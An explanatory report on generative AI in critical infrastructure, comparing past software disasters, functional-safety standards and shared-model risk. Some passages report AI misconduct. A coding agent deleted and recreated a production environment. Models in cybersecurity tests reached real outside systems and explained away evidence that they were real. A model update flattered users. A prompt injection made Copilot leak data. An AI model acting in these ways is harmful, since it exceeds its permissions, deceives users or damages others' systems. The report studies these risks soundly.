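Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, supplies about 8 percent of the state's electricity. It is the first American nuclear plant to use generative AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) describes the tool, Neutron Enterprise, which helps workers find what they need in millions of pages of technical reports and regulations.

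Neutron Enterprise is only partly an example of a general-purpose model. Its maker, Atomic Canyon, trained software on 53 million pages of nuclear documents to represent the meaning of sentences as numbers, so that a search can find relevant passages worded differently from the query. In Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation's first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon*, the company's founder calls the product essentially a search engine. It can still do harm by missing the relevant procedure or returning an outdated one, but a worker can open the document and check.

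Executives at the plant and at Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that the tool could eventually have a more direct role in building and operating nuclear plants. Some lawmakers and AI experts want more guardrails because of this possibility.

Water utilities also seem to be at an early stage. Six specialists wrote in Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector* in September 2026 that utilities needed practical advice on what to do with generative AI today. They described connecting it to critical infrastructure as a possibility people were warning about.

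Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, believes that other operators have moved faster. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) wrote that factories, power grids and data centres are moving AI into the control loop, the cycle in which a controller reads sensors and adjusts equipment. Some operators are exploring agents in mining and at battery, solar and wind farms. He added that boards and investors are pushing for adoption, which leaves less time for testing.

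Lee sees many industrial sites through his work, but his company sells the monitoring he recommends. He gives no count of sites and does not distinguish language models from narrow software, which has helped run industrial equipment for decades. His account makes it plausible that general-purpose models are starting to act on physical equipment, but not that the practice is common.

Pendleton and colleagues likewise write that AI is becoming essential to managing the American grid, without distinguishing between the two kinds of model. They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in. A utility that employs fewer people to question a model's recommendations could therefore move towards autonomous action without changing the model's permissions.

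### What outsiders cannot see

No public register shows which models operators use, or for what. A useful register would list each model and its version, its task, whether a person approves each action, and what equipment the model can reach. Surveys mostly count the firms that use AI, and press releases describe what a company has bought or hopes to do. An operator can let an agent act without approval by changing a setting, and outsiders may not find out. New York's audit of AI at its utilities should provide some of this information.

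Accident records may not fill the gap. Lee warns that many industrial operators collect too little data from their equipment to work out why something went wrong, and that AI will make causes even harder to find. If a model's bad recommendation contributed to an outage at such a site, investigators might never find out.

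## What do past software failures show about small errors with large consequences?

Ordinary software has run power grids, markets and hospitals for decades, and investigators have worked out in detail how some of its worst failures happened. In four cases the original fault was small: a stalled program, a server a technician missed, a list one item too short and a deletion at the wrong moment. The damage was large because of what the software could affect and because people could not see or stop the problem in time.

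### The blackout of August 2003

Shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled while processing an event, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The rest of the control system mostly went on collecting correct readings, but there were far too many for anyone to watch. So the operators relied on alarms to decide where to look, and they did not know that the alarms had stopped.

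When FirstEnergy's main server failed at 14:41, the alarm program, already frozen, moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server, and by 15:08 their diagnostics showed every expected process running. The alarm program was still frozen, and the staff did not check with the control room that alarms were coming through.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off, although none was carrying more power than its emergency rating allowed. Neighbouring grid organisations phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators discounted the warnings because their own screens looked normal. Another major line failed just before 16:06. After that, installed protection probably could not have stopped the failures from spreading, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the investigation by the North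 American grid's reliability organisation.

The blackout affected about 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. NERC refused to list the alarm processor's failure as a cause. It blamed the organisations involved for failings that included having no way to detect that the alarm program had failed and letting the trees grow. It considered each of these failings necessary for the blackout.

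### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker whose automated router sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, reports that the eighth server still held code for a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and that the new code reused the on-off flag that had once activated it. In 2005, Knight had also moved the part of the old code that counted the shares bought or sold, without testing what remained.

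When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started sending orders without a count that would make it stop. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the event.

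### CrowdStrike, 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike sent its customers' computers new rules for detecting attacks. The rule format had 21 fields, but the software on those computers supplied only 20 values, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Earlier rules had accepted anything in the last field, so the software had never needed a 21st value. One of the new rules required that value, so the software read past the end of the list and crashed. Because the software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

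CrowdStrike used a program to check new rules before release, but that program also assumed there would be 21 values. CrowdStrike released new software versions in stages, starting with its own staff, but did not do so for rules. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company relied on the checking program and on the success of earlier rules of this type.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. By then it had reached 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Someone then had to repair each machine by hand. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned hospitals' internet services and detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. At least 239 of the services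 that failed dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical images.

*CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (Parametrix, 2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion. This best-known estimate of the loss comes from an insurance firm's model and leaves out smaller companies and knock-on effects. Health care and banking bore 57 percent of the loss but earn only 20 percent of these companies' revenue (Claims Journal, 2024).

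### Amazon Web Services, 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, one of its main databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in northern Virginia because its entry in the internet's address system was empty. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to a badly timed deletion. Three copies of a program kept the addresses up to date, so that updates could continue if one failed. One copy checked that its list of addresses was the newest before it started, but it ran so slowly that the check was out of date by the time it wrote the list, and it replaced a newer list with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old list during a routine clean-up, which left no addresses.

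The automation could not repair the entry. Engineers found the source within an hour and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. The system that manages AWS's servers depended on the database, and when the database returned, that system had too large a backlog to make progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers tried several remedies before they found one that worked. AWS reports the disruption in hours for each service and gives no figure for customers' losses.

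### What made the faults so costly

Five features of the systems helped to turn small faults into large losses, though no case had all five in full.

| Amplifier | Blackout, 2003 | Knight Capital, 2012 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | AWS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High privilege | No: the program only raised alarms | Yes: it sent orders straight to the market | Yes: it ran in the core of Windows | Yes: it could delete addresses in live use |
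| Wide simultaneous reach | No: one control room, though the grid spread the failure | Partly: one firm, but 154 stocks | Yes: 8.5 million devices | Yes: many services in one region |
| Speed beyond human reaction | Only in the last few minutes | Yes: about 1,500 trades a second | Yes: machines crashed before staff could step in | Yes: the addresses vanished at once |
| Operators lose sight of the system's state | Yes: for about an hour and a half | Partly: staff saw the positions but not their source | No: the crashes were obvious | Partly: some internal tools failed too |
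| Slow manual recovery | Yes: up to four days | No: the orders stopped in 45 minutes, but the losses remained | Yes: repairs by hand | Yes: most of a day |

The alarm program had the least control of the four. It could not open a breaker or move money, yet its failure contributed to one of the largest losses. On the scale of directness used earlier for AI, it would belong with tools that only inform staff. Restricting a model to giving advice therefore does not make it safe if people depend on that advice to know when something is wrong.

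A model's errors may also be harder to notice than a crash. CrowdStrike could withdraw its update after 78 minutes because the failure was obvious. In Ohio, the diagnostics showed that the program was running, even though it was producing nothing. An AI assistant that sorts alarms could work normally by every technical measure and still leave out an important alarm.

Three of the failed safeguards also repeated the fault they were meant to catch or survive. FirstEnergy's backup server took over the stalled program, CrowdStrike's checking program contained the same wrong assumption about the number of values, and AWS's slow copy relied on a check that its own delay had made useless. A second AI model that reviews the first may have this weakness too, especially if both read the same faulty data.

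### Permissions and connections around AI agents

An AI agent reportedly caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in mid-December 2025. According to the Financial Times's sources, as relayed by The Decoder, engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It added that the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving AI tools, which Amazon said had not affected a customer-facing AWS service.

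According to the Financial Times story *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also reports employees saying that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that in these two cases nobody had to get the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI caused outage on humans* agreed that a person could have made the error, but pointed out that in this case an AI agent did.

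Amazon's defence supports examining the deployment as well as the model. If access controls were the problem, the agent's permissions determined how much damage a bad decision could do. The AI may still have contributed, because an engineer with the same permissions might never have thought of deleting the environment. Amazon has not published its internal review. The company has since added "numerous safeguards", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

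The December interruption lasted almost as long as the October outage but did far less harm, because it affected a tool for reporting cloud spending, which few customers need urgently. The October outage stopped other companies' apps and websites, and AWS did not mention an AI agent in its explanation. The harm depended much more on how many services relied on the broken part than on how long it was broken or whether AI had broken it.

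Sometimes a system's deployment context differs from the one its designers intended. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, there was no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended. The same behaviour could have damaged only practice targets if the connection had been closed.

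Anthropic judged that the models in these incidents had behaved recklessly and had explained away evidence that the systems were real, so closing the connection would have limited the harm without correcting the behaviour. The incidents also have a lesson for ordinary errors. An operator who works out the worst case from a system's design documents will get it wrong if the installed system has a connection that the documents leave out, so someone has to test what the model can actually reach.

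### Disasters are a biased sample

The four software failures are famous because they were disasters, so they show that a small fault can do enormous damage, but not how often small faults do. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before without causing a blackout on that scale. Knight's unused code had sat on its servers for nine years, and CrowdStrike had released four earlier sets of rules of the same type without trouble.

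Looking only at disasters also makes it hard to say how much each amplifier contributed. Many harmless updates must also have run with high privileges and reached every customer at once. A fair test would compare the disasters with similar faults that did no serious harm, but companies rarely publish investigations of those.

On a normal workday, about 300 of the more than 6,000 technology companies that Parametrix monitors report an interruption, and about 18 percent of those (54 companies) call it critical. On the day of the CrowdStrike failure, 700 companies reported one, and 39 percent of those (about 273) called it critical. Some earlier outages had led more than 1,000 of these companies to report problems, so the CrowdStrike failure was not the worst by that measure. Technology companies mostly run their cloud services on Linux, which the update did not affect, but it did disrupt hospitals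 and airlines.

The incident rate for an AI model can depend heavily on which records are searched. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found the four incidents, or one per 120 million records. But that search deliberately included many kinds of activity in which such an incident was unlikely. An earlier search found three incidents in about 141,000 cybersecurity test records in which the company thought the model could have reached the internet, or one per 47,000. An operator needs a rate like the second, which measures failures per opportunity to do harm.

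Disasters are still the right cases for studying how severe failures can be, because a few rare losses can add up to more than all the typical ones.

### Conventional faults can be patched

Another objection is that conventional software usually fails the same way under the same conditions, so engineers can reproduce a fault and remove it. CrowdStrike added a missing check to its software six days after the crash and later described the scenario as "now incapable of recurring". A language model's errors vary with the wording of a request and can vary between runs of the same request. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model stopped after it concluded that the systems were real, but it usually carried on when researchers re-ran it from points in the record. A model has no single faulty line that an engineer can correct, and retraining that removes one error may introduce another.

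This variation might keep copies of a model that receive different requests from all failing at the same moment, whereas identical copies of CrowdStrike's software crashed on the same file. However, operators who share a model can still share its weaknesses.

Faults in conventional software can also be hard to find. *Tracking the Blackout bug* (The Register, 2004) reports that the Ohio alarm fault was in a program compiled from four million lines of code. FirstEnergy told investigators that it had never seen that failure before, and its staff did not know how to fix it on the day. AWS's fault appeared only when two copies of a program collided during an unusual delay.

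A patch also fixes only the fault that someone has found. Ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight changed the system involved but did not check whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand".

The fixes most relevant to AI are those that work even when nobody knows what the next fault will be. CrowdStrike now releases new rules to a small group of machines first and lets customers choose when to install them. AWS planned to limit how much capacity an automatic health check can remove from service. Similar limits on what an AI agent may delete, spend or switch off would work whatever caused its mistake. They matter more for a model than for conventional software because engineers cannot simply patch the cause of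 a model's mistake.

Releasing updates in stages would help less with AI than with conventional software. CrowdStrike's faulty rules crashed machines so reliably that a trial on a few dozen would probably have exposed the problem. If a new version of a model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 recommendations, a trial of 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of missing it.

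## How do language models' error rates compare with the failure rates that safety standards allow?

Suppose a language model makes ten decisions an hour, gets 1 percent of them wrong, and one in 100 of those errors is dangerous. It would fail dangerously 100 times as often as the least demanding grade of the main safety standard allows. A model that makes decisions less often might meet the limit, but proving that could take decades or centuries of testing.

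### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly. For example, a system might close a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Closing the valve is a safety function, an action meant to prevent or reduce physical harm. The basic standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Industries such as rail, machinery and chemical processing have their own versions.

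The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a maximum rate of dangerous failure. Engineers choose a level by comparing the risk without the safety function to the risk they will tolerate. If a tank would burst once in ten years without the function, and the owner will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years, the function may fail on no more than one demand in 500, which requires SIL 2.

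| Level | Chance of failure on demand (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The equipment maker PR electronics divides the two columns at one demand a year. An emergency shutdown system for a reactor belongs in the first column, and a system that constantly controls a dangerous process belongs in the second. A rate of 10⁻⁵ failures an hour is one failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

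These limits apply to the whole function, from the sensor to the valve. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, explains that engineers add up the hourly failure rates of the function's parts and compare the total with the limit. A model inside the function could therefore have a failure rate no higher than the limit minus the rates of the sensor and the valve.

### Why software is a special case

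Random hardware failures occur when parts wear out or break. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but manufacturers can measure how often valves of that type stick. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification or design, and it recurs whenever the same conditions return.

Software failures are systematic. The faults that cause them are present from the beginning and never wear in or out (Butler and Finelli, 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). But the inputs that trigger these faults arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too, and engineers can still describe them with a probability of failure per input.

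A comparison of error rates can show that a model falls short of a SIL under IEC 61508, but a low error rate would not be enough to earn one. ABB, another maker of industrial equipment, lists three things that engineers must verify: the numerical failure target, the architecture (such as how many faults the hardware can tolerate), and "systematic capability", which depends on how they designed the function. For software, the standard relies mostly on prescribed methods of design and testing, which become stricter at higher SILs. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

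Most of a language model's errors are also systematic, since they come from its training. But Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, pointed out that AI planning programs can fail even after programmers have removed every bug, because of the way such programs work. They also counted a plan that missed its deadline as a failure. By that standard, a language model that takes a minute to give the right answer would fail in a job that requires a response within a second.

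### What tests of models measured in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes a widely used measure of how often models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as engineering, health and law. The questions are meant to be answerable only by experts. The model has no documents or search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second AI model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, while "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

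Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59 percent on this test and GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55 percent. Google's models had lower rates in October, at 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

The firm calculates the 59 percent rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the model did not get right, including those it answered only partly or declined to answer. If GPT-6.2 Astra got about two-thirds of the questions right, as the best models did in October, it gave wrong answers to about a fifth of all the questions.

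Gemini 4 Carbon's results allow a better estimate. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, was 54. Combined with its hallucination rate, this implies that it got about 59 percent of all the questions right and 4.5 percent wrong. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 7 percent were wrong, which is the figure that matters most to someone who acts on every definite answer.

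None of these percentages is a failure rate per demand, the share of real requests on which the model fails dangerously. Artificial Analysis chooses difficult questions, and in October it dropped those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores although the models had not changed. Staff at a utility may mostly ask easier questions and let the model search their manuals, but in an emergency they may ask harder ones.

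OpenAI's own tests produce much lower figures. Its September launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, then 2 percent about two hours later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs. The difference between 2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 59 percent for its successor is probably almost entirely due to differences between the tests.

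Evidence from real work is more useful. At Penda Health's clinics, experts judged 4.2 percent of the tool's red-alert advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This is closer to a failure rate per demand, because each piece of advice concerned a real patient. But an alarm's most dangerous failure is usually to miss a problem, and the experts reviewed only cases in which the tool had raised an alert. The 4.2 percent therefore excludes patients who needed a red alert and got a green light.

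Tests of physical tasks are at an earlier stage. Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can now do most of the basic tasks in a trial version of its robotics test, on which GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 79. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires a rarely used safety function to work on more than nine demands out of ten.

### From errors per answer to failures per hour

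An engineer can convert a model's error rate into the unit that the standard uses:

Dangerous failures per hour = decisions per hour × share that are wrong × share of wrong decisions that are dangerous

A model that makes ten decisions an hour, with 1 percent of them wrong and one wrong decision in 100 dangerous, would have 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 dangerous failures an hour. That is one every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks of continuous operation. This rate is 100 times the upper limit for SIL 1, which is 0.00001 an hour, and 10,000 times the upper limit for SIL 3.

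These inputs are illustrative, and an operator can change all of them. The rate of dangerous failures would fall to the SIL 1 limit if the model were wrong once in 10,000 decisions instead of once in 100, or if a check caught 99 percent of the dangerous errors. Using the model less would also lower the rate. At one decision a day, the same model would fail dangerously about 0.000004 times an hour, which is within the SIL 1 range.

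A check that catches 99 percent of errors is hard to build if it tends to fail on the same problems as the model. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that separately written versions of a program fail together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version.

The comparison is much more favorable for a model that acts only in emergencies. SIL 1 allows such a model almost one failure in ten demands, so a 1 percent error rate would be well inside the limit, even if every error were dangerous. However, that rate would have to be measured in emergencies like the ones the system will face. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers had no way to use a program's test results in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

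Small hourly failure rates add up across many systems and years, so expecting software to fail less than once in 100,000 hours is more reasonable than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini considered a requirement that an aircraft system cause no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that only just met this requirement would have about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one such failure.

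A SIL is a less suitable standard when the model replaces a person's judgment rather than protective equipment. For example, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that surgeons make many mistakes, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk. An engineer who recommends switching steps on a power grid would not meet a SIL either.

### How much testing would prove it

To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, a tester needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* tests in a row, and that chance falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. If the model fails once, the tester needs about 4,700 tests in total.

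The same rule works for hourly rates, with hours of operation in place of tests. Ruling out a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour takes 30 million hours (about 3,400 years) without a dangerous failure.

| Level | Demands without failure needed to show that the upper limit is met | Continuous operation without dangerous failure needed to show the same |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 340 years |
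| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 34,000 years |

Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years to see one failure. They concluded that industry had to either accept lower reliability requirements or give up trying to measure whether software met them, though neither option appealed to them.

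Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different statistical method. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and about a 10 percent chance of running another year. A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a development method had succeeded ten times out of ten, they would put the chance of success on the eleventh attempt at 11 in 12.

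Language models have one advantage over the systems in these calculations because they are cheap to copy. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli also showed that a system that rarely receives inputs can be tested in much less time if each test is quick. If their example system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from over a million years to 16 days.

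Showing that the model that makes ten decisions an hour meets the SIL 1 limit would take about three million test decisions. A developer could generate that many, but an engineer who spent one minute checking each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. For SIL 3, the checking would take 2,500 years. Artificial Analysis has an AI model mark its tests, but a marking model that missed even a small share of dangerous errors could make a failing model appear to pass. A simulator could check some decisions automatically, such as whether a switching step would overload a line, but its checks would be only as accurate as its representation of the real grid.

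The tester may also have to start again whenever the model changes. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, and that only a long run without failure can restore confidence in it. Developers replace language models every few months, and a new version can be better overall but worse at a particular job. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but 14 points lower on one coding-related test because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

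### What the standards contain on AI

IEC 61508 contains very little about AI. Its part on software lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as a possible design technique, but recommends against it at SIL 2, 3 and 4 and makes no recommendation at SIL 1. The entry concerns the use of AI to correct faults while a system is running, and it predates today's language models. It is therefore not a general ban on AI, although an engineer who uses the technique at SIL 2, 3 or 4 has to justify doing so.

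*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is more recent and broader. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The last category would include using a coding assistant to write the program for an emergency shutdown. But it is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods without setting requirements that a model could pass or fail.

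ISO and IEC have also been drafting a fuller specification, TS 22440. They say the proposed guidance in Part 2 covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional protection around AI. The examples in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* were still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

### If engineers keep the model out of the safety function

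A model does not need a SIL if it is not part of a safety function. It can run a process while separate, conventional equipment shuts the process down whenever the pressure gets too high. Plants already use ordinary control software this way, and the arrangement is sufficient for many uses of AI despite the figures above. The model must not be able to change or switch off the protection, and the protection should not rely on the same data as the model.

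Even then, a model that makes many mistakes can make accidents more frequent by placing more demands on the protective equipment. Suppose the equipment fails on one demand in 200, and its designers expected one demand every ten years. An accident would happen about once in 2,000 years. If the model's mistakes raised demands to one every two years, an accident would happen about once in 400 years with the same equipment.

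The model in the conversion example, with 0.001 dangerous failures an hour, would create almost nine demands a year. The protection against its failures would no longer count as rarely used, so it would have to meet the hourly limits. Under IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, designers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, unless the control system itself meets the standard. The model would fail 100 times as often as that limit, so an operator who replaced ordinary control software with it would have to reassess the protection.

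The reply also fails where no safety function can recognise the harm. A pressure switch can detect dangerous pressure, but conventional grid protection is designed to detect electrical faults, so it may not respond if a model wrongly recommends disconnecting a healthy line that supplies a hospital. Shutting down is also a safe response when a reactor vessel overheats, but shutting down a power supply may itself cause the harm.

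People can make a model part of a safety function without intending to. Many plants rely on an operator to respond to an alarm before automatic shutdown is needed. If a model selects which alarms the operator sees, the response depends on the model, just as FirstEnergy's operators depended on their alarm program in 2003. The engineers who calculate the plant's risk would then have to include the model's failure rate or stop counting on the operator's response.

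## What happens when many operators rely on the same few models?

When operators share a model, each may fail no more often than before, but many can fail at the same time. An operator that assesses only its own deployment will miss this risk. Buying from several developers helps with outages but much less with wrong answers, because different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Common-mode failure and the beta factor

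A common-mode failure, which reliability engineers also call a common cause failure, occurs when one shared cause makes several supposedly separate systems fail at once. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* distinguishes the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. If a technician miscalibrates both pressure sensors on a tank, the root cause is the wrong setting and the coupling factor is that the same person set both. When operators use AI, the coupling factor may be the model or the service that runs it.

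The beta factor, β, is the share of an item's failures that come from a shared cause:

β = rate of common-mode failures ÷ total failure rate

Suppose each of two sensors has a 1 percent chance of being broken when it is needed. If they fail independently, both will be broken 1 time in 10,000. If 10 percent of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both (a β of 10 percent), both will be broken about 11 times in 10,000. Adding the second sensor then cuts the risk about ninefold instead of a hundredfold.

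The safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating β, with about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation and staff competence. It gives values between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. There is no reason to expect those figures to hold for companies that share a language model. The beta-factor model also covers only failures that affect either one item or all of them, whereas a language model's error might affect 30 operators out of 100.

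### One hundred operators

Suppose 100 operators each have a 1 percent chance a year of a serious failure caused by their AI system. On average, one operator a year will have such a failure whether or not they share a model, but the pattern of failures is very different if they do.

| Yearly figures for 100 operators | Independent failures | β = 10% | One fully shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
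| Chance of no failures | 37% | 40% | 99% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% | 1% |

If the operators' failures all have the same cause, all 100 fail together about once a century. If their failures were independent, ten or more would fail in the same year only about once in 13 million years.

A hundred failures at once usually do more harm than a hundred failures at different times. A hospital whose systems are down can send patients elsewhere, and a utility can borrow repair crews, but only if nearby hospitals and utilities are still working. If harm grew with the square of the number of operators that failed in a year, the average yearly harm would be about 50 times as high with a fully shared cause as with independent failures.

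An operator's own assessment would not show any of this. Its chance of failure is 1 percent either way, and its expected loss also looks the same unless it considers whether its neighbours could help. To estimate β, someone has to compare failures at several operators, which rarely have each other's records.

A good record for the whole industry can also be misleading. If failures have a fully shared cause, there is a 90 percent chance that all 100 operators will go ten years without one, compared with about 1 in 23,000 if failures are independent. Ten years without a failure might therefore mean that the systems are very safe, or that they all depend on the same thing and it has not failed yet.

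### Four ways to fail together

Operators that share a model may get the same wrong answer if they ask it similar questions. A heatwave or a market crash could lead them to do so on the same afternoon. The best-documented examples of such shared errors come from experiments rather than infrastructure.

A developer may also change the model for everyone. In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company's tests before release had looked good, but it began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. An operator can often keep using a fixed version of a model, but only until the developer retires it.

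In a supplier outage, the model gives no answer at all. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and the interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models had high error rates for more than ten hours. OpenAI traced the problem to a routine operating-system update that cut many of its processors off from the network. An outage like this affects operators whatever they use the model for. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, the European Central Bank similarly found in November 2026 that the same technology can expose banks and asset managers to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

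Finally, operators may share a security flaw. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed one in its Copilot assistant. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee, and Copilot could then leak company data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no customer who had been harmed. An attacker who finds such a flaw before the vendor does can use it against many operators on the same day, and may deliberately make them fail at the same time.

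### Separately written programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. If the programs fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at once.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent,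 and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. Three points lie on a line when they form either of two angles, but more than one student tested for only one of them. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they did not conclude that it is useless.

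Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, and models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

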